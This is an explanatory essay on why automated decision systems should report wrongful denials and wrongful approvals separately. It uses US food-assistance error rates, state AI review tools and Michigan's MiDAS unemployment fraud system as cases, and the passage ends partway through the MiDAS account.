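# Reporting wrongful denials and wrongful approvals separately in AI decisions

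## Two kinds of error behind one accuracy figure

Public agencies, insurers, courts and online platforms use software to help make decisions about people. Many of these are yes-or-no decisions, such as whether an agency pays a benefit or a court releases a defendant before trial. Some of the software follows fixed rules written by officials. Much of the rest consists of classifiers, programs that learn from past cases to estimate how likely a new case is to belong to a given class, then convert that estimate into an answer. Developers usually summarize the performance of such a system by its accuracy, the share of its decisions that are correct.

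Accuracy gives every mistake the same weight, even when the consequences differ. Refusing food assistance to a family that qualifies may leave them without meals, while paying it to a family that does not qualify costs the public some money. Critics of using a single accuracy figure want developers and agencies to report the two kinds of error separately. Defenders answer that one number is easier to compare and harder to manipulate. Weather forecasters had a version of this argument in the 1880s.

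### Four outcomes, seen from the affected person's side

Approval means the outcome the affected person wants, such as a benefit being paid, a defendant released, a post left up or a question answered. Denial includes refusing or cutting a benefit, detaining a defendant, removing a post and refusing to answer a question. Under the rules and given the facts, a person either deserves approval or does not, and the system either approves or denies.

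| | System approves | System denies |
|---|---|---|
| Person deserved approval | Correct approval | Wrongful denial |
| Person did not deserve approval | Wrongful approval | Correct denial |

This table gives several rates, which people confuse because they divide the same counts by different totals. The wrongful-denial rate is the number of wrongful denials divided by the number of people who deserved approval, so it gives a deserving person's chance of refusal. The wrongful-approval rate is the number of wrongful approvals divided by the number of people who did not deserve approval. The share of denials that are wrong is the number of wrongful denials divided by all denials. An eligible applicant wondering whether to trust the system needs the wrongful-denial rate, while an appeals officer reviewing refusals needs the share of denials that are wrong. These two figures can differ widely,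 depending partly on the base rate, which is the share of all cases that deserve a given outcome. A system's error profile is its wrongful-denial and wrongful-approval rates, overall and for each group of people.

Statisticians call the two errors "false positives" and "false negatives", but these terms are ambiguous here because "positive" means whatever the system is designed to detect.

| Setting | What "positive" means | A "false positive" | From the person's side |
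|---|---|---|---|
| Fraud detection | The claim is fraudulent | An honest claimant loses a payment | Wrongful denial |
| Bail | The defendant will reoffend | A defendant who would not have reoffended stays in jail | Wrongful denial |
| Medical testing | The patient has the disease | A healthy patient gets treatment | Wrongful approval |
| Hiring and admissions | The candidate will succeed | A candidate gets in and then fails | Wrongful approval |

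An explainer on algorithmic fairness from the Bipartisan Policy Center, a Washington think tank, covers two of these settings. Its simulated admissions tool predicts graduation, so a false positive is a student who is admitted and then drops out. COMPAS, a risk-scoring tool for criminal courts, predicted reoffending, so a false positive was a defendant who was wrongly marked as a future offender and risked losing their liberty. Keeping false positives low therefore protects defendants from wrongful harm, but in admissions it does not protect applicants who would have graduated from being rejected.

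The scheme fits medicine loosely, because nobody wants treatment for a disease they do not have. If treatment counts as approval, a missed case is a wrongful denial and unnecessary treatment is a wrongful approval.

### Two systems that are both 95% accurate

Suppose 10,000 people apply for a benefit and 8,000 of them are eligible. System A wrongly denies 100 people and wrongly approves 400, while System B wrongly denies 400 and wrongly approves 100.

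| | System A | System B |
|---|---|---|
| Wrongful denials | 100 | 400 |
| Wrongful approvals | 400 | 100 |
| Accuracy | 95% | 95% |
| Wrongful-denial rate | 1.25% | 5% |
| Wrongful-approval rate | 20% | 5% |
| Share of denials that are wrong | 5.9% | 17.4% |
| Total harm at a cost ratio of 4 to 1 | 800 | 1,700 |

Each system makes 500 mistakes in 10,000 decisions, so each is 95% accurate. System A denies 1,700 people, 100 of them eligible. System B denies 2,300, 400 of them eligible. An agency running system B could truthfully report an error rate of 5% for eligible applicants, and an advocate could truthfully report that 17.4% of its denials are wrong. Both figures refer to the same 400 people. Because eligible applicants outnumber ineligible ones four to one, system B makes four times as many wrongful denials as wrongful approvals, even though its 5% error rate for both groups looks even-handed.

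The last row depends on how many wrongful approvals someone considers as bad as one wrongful denial, which the data can't determine. At a ratio of 4 to 1, system A does 100 × 4 + 400 = 800 units of harm and system B does 400 × 4 + 100 = 1,700. System A does less harm at any ratio above 1 and system B does less at any ratio below 1, so the exact ratio hardly matters when choosing between these two.

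Real choices are usually harder. A system C might wrongly deny only 60 people but wrongly approve 700. Its accuracy is 92.4%, so a buyer who ranks by accuracy would reject it. If a wrongful denial does 4 times as much harm as a wrongful approval, the buyer would be right, since C does 940 units of harm and A does 800. If it does 10 times as much, C does less harm than A, 1,300 units against 1,400. The two systems do equal harm at 7.5 times, so here the buyer has to know roughly how much worse a wrongful denial is than a wrongful approval.

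Some fields have estimates of that kind, though they tend to be wide. *Aligning Evaluation with Clinical Priorities* (2025) estimates that unnecessary treatment for syphilis is between a tenth and a hundredth as bad as a missed case, and uses one-thirtieth as a working value. Outside medicine, there is often no agreed figure.

### From a cost ratio to an approval threshold

Most classifiers estimate a probability before making a decision. The system approves an application when the estimated probability that it deserves approval is above the approval threshold. A short calculation gives this threshold from the relative harm of wrongful denials and wrongful approvals.

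Let q be the probability that a particular person deserves approval. Let C_WA be the cost of a wrongful approval and C_WD the cost of a wrongful denial, and let correct decisions cost nothing. If the system approves, it makes a mistake with probability 1 − q, so the expected cost is (1 − q) × C_WA. If it denies, the expected cost is q × C_WD. Approving is the cheaper choice when

(1 − q) × C_WA < q × C_WD

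and, after collecting the terms in q, when

q > C_WA / (C_WA + C_WD).

If a wrongful denial counts as four times as bad as a wrongful approval, the threshold is 1 / (1 + 4), or 0.2. The system should then approve a person who has a 30% chance of being eligible, even though most such people will turn out to be ineligible. With the working value for syphilis, a ratio of 30 to 1, the threshold falls to 1/31, so a doctor should treat any patient whose chance of infection is above about 3%.

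If the two errors are equally bad, the best threshold is 0.5, which also makes the most decisions correct. A developer who aims for accuracy is therefore treating the errors as equally bad, usually without deciding to. Elkan (2001), in *The Foundations of Cost-Sensitive Learning*, points out that standard learning algorithms aim for accuracy and so implicitly use a threshold of 0.5. Flores, Schiff and colleagues (2025), in *A Consequentialist Critique of Binary Classification Evaluation*, show that if each error counts as a loss of one half, accuracy equals one minus twice the average loss per decision. Their example is criminal sentencing, where maximising accuracy treats a wrongful imprisonment and a wrongful release as equally bad, which few legal systems would accept.

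A developer can account for the cost ratio either by rebalancing the training data or by moving the decision threshold after training. Elkan proved how much rebalancing is needed. To make a learner with a threshold of 0.5 behave as though its threshold were 0.2, the developer multiplies the number of undeserving examples by 0.2/0.8, which means keeping a quarter of them. But Elkan also argued that rebalancing has little effect on Bayesian classifiers and decision trees, the standard methods of the time, and recommended training on the unaltered data and then moving the threshold.

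The formula has conditions. The probabilities must be calibrated: among people to whom the system assigns 0.2, about 20% should really deserve approval. The costs must also share one baseline, and here Elkan caught a mistake in a well-known German credit dataset. Its published costs are 5 for lending to someone who defaults, 1 for refusing someone who would have repaid, and 0 for a correct decision of either kind. The 5 is money the bank lost and the 1 is profit it never made. The threshold for lending comes out at five-sixths whichever way one keeps the books, but the totals mislead as soon as someone compares two different groups of applicants. (Systems A and B escape this problem, because they face the same 10,000 people.)

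The harm from an error can also differ from case to case. Elkan gives the example of a card issuer that earns 2% on a legitimate purchase it approves, loses the whole amount on a fraudulent one, gains $20 by refusing a fraudulent purchase, and loses $20 in goodwill by refusing a legitimate one. The issuer should then approve a $50 purchase if it is at least 77% likely to be legitimate, but a $1,000 purchase only if that likelihood is above 96%. In decisions about people, the harm from a wrongful denial likewise depends on how much the person stands to lose and whether they can get the decision reversed in time.

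### Where the complaint against accuracy began

In the spring of 1884 Sergeant J. P. Finley of the US Army Signal Corps forecast, district by district, whether tornadoes would occur. *The Finley Affair* (Murphy, 1996) pools the results of 2,803 forecasts, 96.6% of which were correct. Within two months the critic G. K. Gilbert pointed out that a forecaster who said "no tornado" every time would have scored 98.2%. That forecaster would have missed all 51 tornadoes, whereas Finley correctly forecast 28 of them but raised 72 false alarms. By 1890 the debate had extended to the consequences of errors, when another writer, Nichols, observed that a probability high enough to justify a tornado warning might be too low to justify an ordinary forecast.

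A similar problem arose in machine learning a century later. In *The Case against Accuracy Estimation for Comparing Induction Algorithms*, Provost, Fawcett and Kohavi (1998) compared standard learning algorithms on benchmark datasets and reported "serious concerns" about ranking them by accuracy. Provost and Fawcett later explained, in *Robust Classification for Imprecise Environments*, that such a ranking assumes the classes are roughly similar in size and all errors are equally serious. If one class outnumbers the other 999 to 1, a classifier that always guesses the larger class is 99.9% accurate. They preferred the ROC graph, which plots the share of positives a classifier catches against the share of negatives it wrongly flags, at every threshold.

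### The case for a single figure

Researchers still often use accuracy, though warnings about it continue. Flores and colleagues used a language model to sort the metrics in 2,610 papers from three conferences held in 2024. Accuracy was the most common choice, at over 50%, at both ICML, a leading machine-learning conference, and FAccT, a conference on fairness, accountability and transparency. *Evaluating Supervised Machine Learning Models* (2026) reported experiments on breast-cancer and kidney-disease data and concluded that accuracy alone cannot support a clinical evaluation when a missed diagnosis may do severe harm.

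People report accuracy partly out of habit, but it also has advantages. *ROC vs. Accuracy vs. AROC*, a blog post that summarises a discussion with Foster Provost, lists several. People readily understand what accuracy means and how one more error changes it. It measures the decisions a system actually makes, whereas an ROC curve includes decisions it might have made at other thresholds. Accuracy also varies less by chance than the error rate for a small class, which is based on few cases. If only 20 people in a test set were ineligible, one more wrongful approval would raise the wrongful-approval rate by five percentage points.

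Reporting both rates may also not show which of two systems an agency should buy, if system A has the lower wrongful-denial rate and system B has the lower wrongful-approval rate. Provost and Fawcett acknowledge this problem with their own graph, which they say does "a poor job of aiding the choice of classifiers" unless one classifier is better everywhere.

When several rates are available, each vendor can lead with the one that flatters it. A can advertise that it turns away barely 1% of eligible applicants, and B that it approves a quarter as many ineligible ones as its rival. A single measure that the buyer fixes in advance leaves less room for this, but that measure need not be accuracy, and requiring every vendor to publish both rates would prevent much of this selective reporting.

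A stronger alternative is a single number that includes the cost of each kind of error. The idea goes back to the Finley dispute, in which the philosopher C. S. Peirce offered a formula for the average profit per prediction. *Cost-Sensitive Evaluation for Binary Classifiers* (Lombardo, Casoli and colleagues, 2025) defines a weighted accuracy that runs from 0 to 1 and always ranks systems by total cost when costs do not vary from case to case. If a wrongful denial costs four times as much as a wrongful approval, each eligible applicant gets a weight of 0.8 and each ineligible applicant 0.2. System A then scores 97.6% and system B 95.0%. Weighted accuracy is as easy to read as ordinary accuracy, and it shows a difference between the two systems that ordinary accuracy misses.

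Lombardo and colleagues acknowledge that costs may be hard to estimate and may differ from one case to the next, and that a total measured on one dataset may not carry over to another with a different mix of cases. They offer a way to reweight for the mix. Flores and colleagues handle uncertainty about costs by averaging a system's losses over a range of plausible cost ratios. If everyone agrees that a wrongful denial is between 2 and 10 times as bad as a wrongful approval, the relevant thresholds run from 0.33 down to 0.09, and the system's performance at 0.7 doesn't matter. The method requires a system that outputs probabilities and some agreement about the range of ratios.

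Readers cannot recover the two error counts from a weighted total alone. A total of 800 at 4 to 1 fits system A, but it also fits a system with 200 wrongful denials and no wrongful approvals, or one with 800 wrongful approvals and no wrongful denials. Given the two error rates and the base rate, however, readers can calculate the total at whatever ratio they think is right. For system A at 4 to 1, the harm per applicant is 4 × 1.25% × 0.8 plus 20% × 0.2, which is 0.08, or 800 for the 10,000 applicants.

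How much this matters depends on who sets the cost ratio. Elkan's card issuer bears the cost of both errors, in lost money or lost goodwill, and can reasonably add them together. Provost and Fawcett illustrate unequal costs with fraud, supposing that a missed case (a wrongful approval) costs 25 times as much as a false alarm (a wrongful denial). At that ratio, the system should approve only when the probability that the account-holder is honest is above 0.96. An honest customer whose account the bank has frozen might choose a different ratio. The split is sharper with public benefits, because a wrongful denial harms the applicant, while the treasury pays for a wrongful approval.

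## US food assistance, where only one kind of error costs the state money

The Supplemental Nutrition Assistance Program (SNAP), formerly known as food stamps, gives low-income households in the United States money each month for groceries. In fiscal 2025, which ended that September, it served 42.4 million people and paid $95.8 billion in benefits, according to *Paying for Payment Errors* (Corinth, 2026), a working paper from the American Enterprise Institute, a think tank that favors free markets. The federal government writes most of the rules and until now has paid the whole cost of the benefits. The states take applications, decide who qualifies and for how much, and pay part of the cost of running the program.

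The US Department of Agriculture (USDA) already does much of what critics of a single accuracy figure want, publishing one SNAP error rate for payments and another for denials. In 2025 Congress made large costs for states depend on the payment error rate alone, so states now have a strong financial reason to reduce payment errors but very little financial reason to reduce errors in denials.

### How SNAP audits itself

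Every month each state reviews a sample of the households receiving SNAP, and a separate sample of households it has refused, suspended or cut off. Federal reviewers then recheck some of those cases, and USDA uses their findings to set the official error rates, according to the USDA Food and Nutrition Service's *SNAP Quality Control Annual Reports*.

The payment error rate is based on households receiving benefits. Reviewers work out what each household should have received and compare it with what the state paid. If a household qualified for $300, the error is $100 whether it got $400 or $200. In fiscal 2026, reviewers ignore differences of up to $58 a month, but if a household did not qualify at all, the whole payment is an error, however small. The rate is the sum of these errors divided by the total benefits paid.

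USDA (2026) announced a national payment error rate of 10.62% for fiscal 2025, or $10.1 billion in improper payments. Bergh and Rosenbaum (2026) split this rate into 9.28% overpayments and 1.33% underpayments in *New Data Underscore SNAP Cost Shift's Harm to Low-Income Families*, a paper from the Center on Budget and Policy Priorities (CBPP), a research group that campaigns for aid to people on low incomes. They also note that most overpayments went to households that qualified for SNAP but received the wrong amount. The payment error rate differs from a wrongful-approval rate because it measures dollars instead of people and includes money that eligible families should have received and didn't. Since 2022, according to CBPP's *SNAP Includes Extensive Payment Accuracy System*, reviewers have also treated a household's entire benefit as an overpayment when the state made certain procedural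 errors, even if the household was eligible and the amount correct.

The case and procedural error rate covers households that the state turned away or cut off. It rose from 23% in fiscal 2016 to 44.5% in fiscal 2023, which is still the featured year on the USDA Food and Nutrition Service's page of annual reports, updated in March 2026. A case counts as an error if anything on a fairly long list went wrong, according to the breakdown in the agency's *SNAP Case and Procedural Error Rates*.

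| What reviewers checked in fiscal 2023 | Faults found |
|---|---|
| The decision to deny, suspend or terminate | Inaccurate in 17% of cases, insufficient in 2% |
| Content of the notice to the household | Inaccurate in 18%, unclear in 15%, required wording missing in 4% |
| Timing of the decision | Late in 13%, early in 3% |
| Sending of the notice | Never sent in 7%, late in 4% |
| Requests for proof of circumstances | Incorrect in 17% |

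A state can correctly refuse an applicant whose income is too high and still commit a procedural error if its letter leaves out a required phrase. Procedural errors matter because applicants who get no notice, or can't understand it, will struggle to appeal. But these errors are not wrongful denials, so the share of denials that were wrong was closer to 17% than to 44.5%.

The 17% is the share of denials that are wrong. The wrongful-denial rate is the share of eligible applicants who are denied, so it also depends on how many applicants a state denies. Suppose 100 families apply, 17% of the state's denials are wrong, and all its approvals are right. If the state denies 30 families, it wrongly denies about 5 of the 75 eligible ones, or roughly 7%. If it denies 60, it wrongly denies about 10 of the 50 eligible ones, or roughly 20%. A state could therefore make applying much harder without changing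 the share of its denials that are wrong.

Other losses may not show up at all. If an agency asks for a pay slip, sends the proper notices and closes the case when nothing arrives, it may have followed every procedure even though the family's income would have qualified them for benefits. A family that gives up before filing an application is in neither sample.

### What the 2025 law makes states pay for

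From October 2027, Public Law 119-21, signed on July 4, 2025 and popularly called the One Big Beautiful Bill Act, will require most states to pay a share of SNAP benefits for the first time. Each state's share depends on its payment error rate. The last column gives Bergh and Rosenbaum's count of the states in each band in fiscal 2025.

| Payment error rate | State's share of benefits | States in fiscal 2025 |
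|---|---|---|
| Below 6% | 0% | 9 |
| 6% to under 8% | 5% | 6 |
| 8% to under 10% | 10% | 16 |
| 10% or more | 15% | 19, of which 6 qualify for a delay |

For fiscal 2028, a state may choose to use its error rate from either fiscal 2025 or fiscal 2026. From fiscal 2029 on, its share depends on its error rate three years earlier. However, a state with a rate above 13.33% in fiscal 2025 pays nothing until fiscal 2029, and a state above that level in fiscal 2026 pays nothing until fiscal 2030. Corinth cites a report that Congress added this exception to win over the senators from Alaska, which has the country's highest error rate, at 23%.

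The exception penalizes some states for improving. New Jersey cut its rate from 14.33% to 6.86% in one year, more than any other state. Bergh and Rosenbaum estimate that it may now owe about $100 million for fiscal 2028, whereas it would have owed nothing that year with a rate above 13.33%. A small difference in the rate can also change a state's bill substantially. Michigan, at 9.89%, is on track to pay about $300 million. Another 0.11 percentage points would have moved it into the 15% band and added about $150 million. Because the rates come from samples, a state can fall on either side of a threshold by chance. Bauer and Schanzenbach (2026), in *The SNAP state cost-shift policy leaves the program's existence to chance*, find that chance alone will make states' shares fluctuate considerably from year to year.

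The law has no comparable charge for wrongful denials. Once a state pays a share of benefits, it also saves money on every household it doesn't enroll, eligible or not. Starting in October 2026, the same law cuts the federal share of administrative costs from 50% to 25%, which leaves states with less federal money to pay the staff who check applications.

### Which households lower a state's error rate

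Critics of the law often point out that a wrongful denial never enters the payment error rate. It is tempting to conclude that a state can improve its rate by turning people away, but Corinth shows that this is only true of some people. Write B for the benefit a state pays a household, f for the error in that payment (zero if it falls within the tolerance), and R for the state's payment error rate:

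R = (sum of f over all enrolled households) / (sum of B over all enrolled households).

The state's error rate, R, is the average of each household's expected error as a share of its benefit (f/B), weighted by benefit size. Enrolling a household therefore lowers the state's rate if that household's f/B is below the current R.

Take a state that pays $10 million in benefits and makes $600,000 of errors.

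| | Benefits paid | Errors | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | $10,000,000 | $600,000 | 6.0% |
| Enroll households due $500,000 and pay them correctly | $10,500,000 | $600,000 | 5.7% |
| Enroll hard-to-verify households, with $100,000 of error in $500,000 of payments | $10,500,000 | $700,000 | 6.7% |
| Drop households that were correctly receiving $500,000 | $9,500,000 | $600,000 | 6.3% |

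The break-even point for the new group is $30,000 of error, which is 6% of $500,000. The error rate would probably be well below 6% for households like a retired couple on a fixed pension, but it might not be for households like a mother with irregular shifts at two jobs whose brother sometimes stays with the family. The state therefore has a reason to keep out complicated households and seek out simple ones, including poor families who clearly qualify for large benefits but have never applied.

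This condition implies an approval threshold. Let q again be the probability that a household is eligible, and suppose that if it is eligible the state will pay it the right amount. If it isn't, the whole payment is an error. The expected error as a share of the benefit is then 1 − q, and approval lowers the state's rate only when

1 − q < R, or q > 1 − R.

A state with a 10% error rate would approve only households that are more than 90% likely to qualify, and a state with a 6% error rate would require more than 94%. These thresholds imply that a wrongful approval is 9 times as bad as a wrongful denial in the first state and about 16 times in the second. Few people who run a food program would defend either ratio, and Congress did not choose them openly. They result from dividing errors by payments. The threshold also gets stricter as a state's error rate falls, because an additional doubtful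 case raises a low error rate more than a high one.

States cannot lawfully deny people benefits based on odds like these, because anyone who meets the federal rules has a right to them. But states have some control over how much proof they ask for. When a state demands another document, it becomes surer of the households that provide it and drops those that can't. This has much the same effect on the error rate as raising the threshold.

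Once a household is enrolled, underpaying it raises the state's error rate more than overpaying it by the same amount. If a state's only recipient should get $300, overpaying by $100 gives an error rate of 100/400, or 25%, while underpaying by $100 gives 100/200, or 50%. Corinth calculates that in a large state with a 10% error rate, a $100 underpayment to one household raises the rate as much as a $122 overpayment. Overpaying by exactly $58 gives a lower error rate than paying the right amount, because the extra money counts toward total benefits but not as an error. Corinth suggests dividing errors by the benefits households should have received, which would remove both effects. It is unclear whether Congress knew about them, as the formula predates the law.

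Economists have long studied how people put their effort into the part of a job that is measured and paid for. The advice now reaching states encourages the same behavior. U.S. Digital Response's *Is This Working?*, a guide to reducing the payment error rate, recommends that states "focus on the right errors", meaning those above $58 and those involving wholly ineligible households. This is sensible for a state facing a nine-figure bill, but a family that the state underpays by $50 a month loses $600 a year, and correcting that mistake would barely change the state's error rate.

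### What the fall in enrollment can and can't show

The number of households on SNAP fell by 9.9% between June 2025 and April 2026, although unemployment rose from 4.1% to 4.3%. Caseloads fell in every state except Alaska and halved in Arizona. PBS News' *Enrollment in SNAP grocery aid is dropping faster than expected* (2026) reported a drop of more than 13% over 12 months, much larger than the government had estimated.

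Cost sharing is one possible cause, but the law also extended work requirements to people aged 55 to 64 and to more parents, and ended eligibility for some refugees and asylum seekers. To look for an effect of cost sharing, Corinth compared states by how much they could gain from lowering their error rates before its first years. States with error rates between 6% and 13.33% could reduce their bills for two years by lowering their rates in fiscal 2026. States below 6% were already safe from the bill for the first of those years, and states above 13.33% were better off staying there. If states were reducing enrollment to avoid the bill, the middle group should have reduced it the most.

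Caseloads fell slightly more in the 33 middle states, by an average of 10.3%, compared with 7.0% in the eight states with the lowest error rates and 7.2% in the ten jurisdictions with the highest. Without Arizona, the average for the middle states is 9.0%. Corinth then compared the groups month by month, allowing for fixed differences between states and for national trends, and found no statistically significant difference. When he gave larger states more weight, the decline was, if anything, largest where the incentive was weakest.

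Corinth acknowledges that a comparison between groups of states can't detect a change that happened in all of them, and states in every group appear to have tightened their procedures. In a survey by the American Public Human Services Association, 74% of the 39 states that responded had revised their interviews and added more probing questions. Georgia's error rate has been above 13.33% for two years in a row, so the state seemingly had no reason to lower it in fiscal 2026. Yet according to Bergh and Rosenbaum, Georgia now makes most households prove their eligibility twice as often. Its officials may have been preparing for fiscal 2030, when the exception ends.

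The total caseload is also a poor measure of the behavior that Corinth's own formula predicts, because a state that drops complicated households and recruits simple ones could end up with as many households as before. The total doesn't distinguish people who lost benefits because the new rules exclude them, which is a correct denial, from people who still qualified but couldn't get through on the phone. A better test would follow hard-to-verify households, such as those with irregular earnings, and compare inaccurate denials before and after July 2025. SNAP's reviewers check the accuracy of denials every month, but the 17% figure from fiscal 2023 predates the law.

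Arizona offers the most direct evidence that eligible people lost food assistance, though it is one unusual state. Its officials set a goal of cutting the payment error rate from 10.8% in fiscal 2025 to below 6%, and demanded more documents from applicants. The state had also recently laid off hundreds of eligibility workers. Bergh and Rosenbaum report that Arizona apparently refused applicants who could not document who lived in their home, even when it had no reason to doubt them. Some applicants said they had to find someone to sign a statement that nobody else lived there. The state has since reversed that policy. Other applicants waited months for a decision or could not reach anyone to complete the required interview. These accounts show that some of the lost cases were eligible households, but not how much of the 50% decline they explain.

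### The dispute over cost sharing

CBPP wants Congress to delay cost sharing by two years for every state and eventually repeal it. Bergh and Rosenbaum argue that states have had too little time. Training an eligibility worker can take a year or more, new computer systems take several years, and states had made most of the decisions behind the fiscal 2025 rates before the law existed. They also argue that the law gives states a reason to put obstacles in front of eligible families. Enrollment has fallen more than forecast, which they see as a sign that states are already doing this. That is plausible, but the forecast may have been wrong for other reasons, such as underestimating the effect of the new work requirements.

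Defenders of the law say that a state running the program has little reason to spend its own money preventing mistakes if the federal government pays for them. In *States Are Working to Reduce SNAP Payment Errors*, a post for the libertarian Cato Institute, Turman (2026) opposes using the farm bill to delay cost sharing, arguing that high-error states would keep billing federal taxpayers for improper benefits. AEI's *Why Congress Shouldn't Change SNAP's New Payment Error Approach* (2026) adds that the debate has neglected low-income households, the people improper payments affect most, and that many of the errors are correctable mistakes by participants or officials.

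AEI has a point here, and its opponents' evidence supports it. Households usually have to repay benefits they should not have received, even if the state made the mistake, and Bergh and Rosenbaum say that state agencies were at fault for more than half of the overpaid dollars in fiscal 2023. A family that gets $100 a month too much may later face a debt it can't pay. A wrongful approval in SNAP can therefore harm the applicant as well as the taxpayer, so the ratio of harm from a wrongful denial to harm from a wrongful approval is lower than it would be if families could keep the money. It is still hard to believe that the ratio is anywhere near the 1 to 9 or 1 to 16 implied by the formula.

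Maxwell School's *Heflin Discusses SNAP Payment Errors in Newsweek Article* quotes Colleen Heflin, a professor of public administration, who expects the extra scrutiny to fall on the neediest because the poorest households get the largest benefits and an error there costs the state more. Corinth thinks some of the neediest could be the most attractive to enroll, because a large benefit does more to lower the error rate when the state pays it correctly. Both can be right, depending on whether a given poor household is easy or hard to verify.

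Congress could keep the cost shares that make states pay for overpayments and add a charge for inaccurate denials. The charge would need a cleaner measure than the case and procedural error rate, which FRAC (2026), an anti-hunger group, describes as roughly a measure of access to SNAP. A state that had to pay based on the 44.5% rate would probably start by fixing the wording of its letters, because that is cheaper than reconsidering its decisions.

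### The software states have bought

Several states have turned to AI to lower their payment error rates. Rebecca Plevin investigated these systems for Proof News in *As Trump Overhauls Food Stamps, States Turn to AI for Help*, and Blake's Newsweek article, *SNAP Benefits Face an AI Shift*, relays many of her findings. *States are betting on AI to catch SNAP errors* (2026), a Marketplace radio program on which Plevin appeared, called the systems untested.

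Officials have given the most detail about Michigan's tool. The Michigan Case Accuracy Review Assistant, or MiCARA, combines AI with fixed rules to look for errors and inconsistencies in a case before the state approves it. A caseworker then decides what to do. In March 2026 David Knezek, chief operating officer of the state's health and human services department, told a state Senate subcommittee that the department had done 17,500 of these reviews in three months. He called this "a massive improvement" over what staff could do by hand, and said the tool had caught more than $150,000 in potential payment errors. Blake gives that sum alongside the 17,500 reviews, but Michigan Public's *ACLU of Michigan questions use of AI in assessing SNAP payments* (2026) connects it to about 1,500 of them. The average is about $9 a review if the sum covers all 17,500, and about $100 if it covers only the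 1,500.

Either way, the sum is small compared with the state's problem. If a 10% share comes to $300 million, Michigan pays out about $3 billion a year, and it would have to eliminate more than $100 million of errors annually to cut its error rate from 9.89% to 6%. The state is spending $37.5 million on the whole effort, according to Michigan Capitol Confidential's *Michigan spends $37.5M to lower SNAP payment error rate*. MiCARA was new in March and may be catching far more by now.

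Michigan has not disclosed how often MiCARA flags a case that has nothing wrong with it, so the "potential errors" it flags could be mostly real mistakes or mostly false alarms. A caseworker may review a wrongly flagged case and approve it anyway, so a false alarm does not always lead to a wrongful denial. But it can delay a payment or prompt a request for more documents, which some eligible families will not manage to supply. To judge the tool, an outsider would need to know how many cases it flagged, how many of those flags were correct, and what happened to the families who were flagged incorrectly.

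A second gap is that applications a caseworker has already refused seem to fall outside these checks, because officials say the department uses MiCARA on cases it is about to approve and pay. The same software could presumably check refused applications for families who should have qualified, but finding them would do little to help the state meet its target.

Nevada bought a system from SAS, a software company, for about $1 million. Each month, it scores the state's benefit decisions by how likely they are to be wrong and how much money is at stake, so that staff can review the highest-scoring ones first. SAS reports that caseworkers used it to find $130,000 in monthly overpayments during the first two months. (The Nevada Independent's *Nevada will pay $19M more for SNAP this year* mentions a $2.1 million contract to reduce errors, approved in January, which may or may not be the same one.)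 Michigan has given no such assurance, but Nevada has said that its system has not led to any wrongful denials or delayed benefits. It has not explained how it checked.

Nevada's error rate was 6.22% in fiscal 2025, and Bergh and Rosenbaum estimate that exceeding 6% will cost the state about $50 million. That estimate implies that Nevada pays out roughly $1 billion a year in benefits, so it would have to eliminate about $2.2 million of errors to reach the lowest band. Doing so would save the state more than $20 for each dollar of error eliminated. If the software kept eliminating $130,000 of overpayments a month, the rate would fall to about 6.06%, still slightly too high. This gives officials a strong incentive to ask for one more document in doubtful cases.

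West Virginia has spent nearly $900,000 on the same SAS product and expects it to be fully operational by early 2027. That is too late to affect the state's share for fiscal 2028 or 2029, because the shares for those years depend on error rates from years that have already ended. Florida, which could owe $900 million by Bergh and Rosenbaum's estimate, has set aside $4 million for machine-learning software. Garcia reported in *Florida may hire an AI vendor* that Republican legislative leaders added the money just before finalizing the budget. Seven Democratic members of Congress from Florida called the technology "new and relatively unproven" in an August letter to the state.

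Corinth's condition suggests that the software could instead reduce wrongful denials. In the worked example, hard-to-verify households raised the state's error rate because 20% of what they received was wrong. If software helped caseworkers find and correct mistakes in benefit amounts, cutting that share to 5%, enrolling the same households would lower the state's error rate to 5.95%, so the state would gain by including them. Much depends on whether a caseworker who sees a flag corrects the benefit or asks the family for more proof, and on how many other cases are waiting.

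Officials in Michigan, Nevada and West Virginia have said that their systems assist caseworkers and do not replace them. The ACLU of Michigan, a civil liberties group, is still concerned, and wrote to ask the state for details of the tool and warn that relying on AI could lead the state to deny eligible applicants. The group had reason to ask, because an earlier automated system in Michigan had wrongly accused tens of thousands of unemployment claimants of fraud.

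## Michigan's automated unemployment fraud accusations

Michigan's Unemployment Insurance Agency, which pays weekly benefits to people who have lost their jobs, began using the earlier system, the Michigan Integrated Data Automated System (MiDAS), in October 2013. Over the next two years the agency accused about 40,000 people of fraud. When it reviewed about 22,000 of its findings, it reversed 93% of them. That figure is the share of reviewed accusations that were wrong, though headlines such as Government Technology's *Michigan Integrated Data Automated System Experiences 93 Percent Error Rate* treated it as the system's error rate. It doesn't measure how often MiDAS accused honest claimants or how much fraud the system missed.

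Before MiDAS, the agency had been criticized as too lenient. Michigan Public's *Audit uncovers costly mistakes and fraud at unemployment office* (2011) reported that overpayments and fraud had cost the state an estimated $260 million. A consulting firm, CSG Government Solutions, then advised the agency to change a culture in which staff were reluctant to find fraud because they thought it was too hard on claimants. Law professor Michele Gilman's *Code and Consequences* (2026) reports that when the agency adopted MiDAS, it laid off a third of its staff, including nearly all its fraud investigators.

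### From a mismatch to a seized tax refund

The fullest account of how MiDAS worked is a 2020 opinion from the U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of Michigan in *Cahoo v. Fast Enterprises LLC*, a lawsuit brought by claimants. MiDAS followed fixed rules, called "logic trees", rather than learning from past cases. The agency wrote the rules, and a software company, FAST Enterprises, turned them into code.

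The process began when a claimant's account differed from an employer's. Some employers reported wages by the quarter, and the agency's rules could spread that total evenly over the quarter's 13 weeks. A man who earned $6,500 in the first half of a quarter, lost his job, and truthfully claimed benefits for the second half would appear to have earned $500 in every week he claimed. One plaintiff, Khadija Cole, received a notice crediting her with exactly $733.45 a week for 13 weeks in a row. Ordinary bookkeeping could also cause a mismatch. Northern Express, a Michigan newspaper, described a woman who was paid every two weeks and reported half of each paycheck as her weekly income, while her employer reported what she actually earned each week.

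MiDAS then issued a multiple-choice questionnaire. Claimants had 10 days to answer online or 14 days on paper. If they didn't answer, the rules treated them as having knowingly and intentionally misled the agency. Some answers also led to a fraud finding, even when the claimant wrote that any false statement was unintentional. Fraud requires intent, but MiDAS had no means of assessing it. CSG had advised the agency to make the form clearer and to state the allegation and the possible penalty. The agency's new form did neither and dropped the old form's warning that failing to reply would lead to a fraud finding.

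Claimants then received notices demanding the overpaid benefits plus a penalty. The penalty was twice the overpayment if that was under $500, and four times otherwise. In Cole's case, MiDAS calculated an overpayment of $362 a week, or $4,706 over 13 weeks, and added a penalty of $18,824. Claimants had 30 days to appeal. After that, MiDAS sent a demand letter and, if they did not pay, intercepted their state and federal tax refunds. If the refunds didn't cover the debt, the agency took money from their wages.

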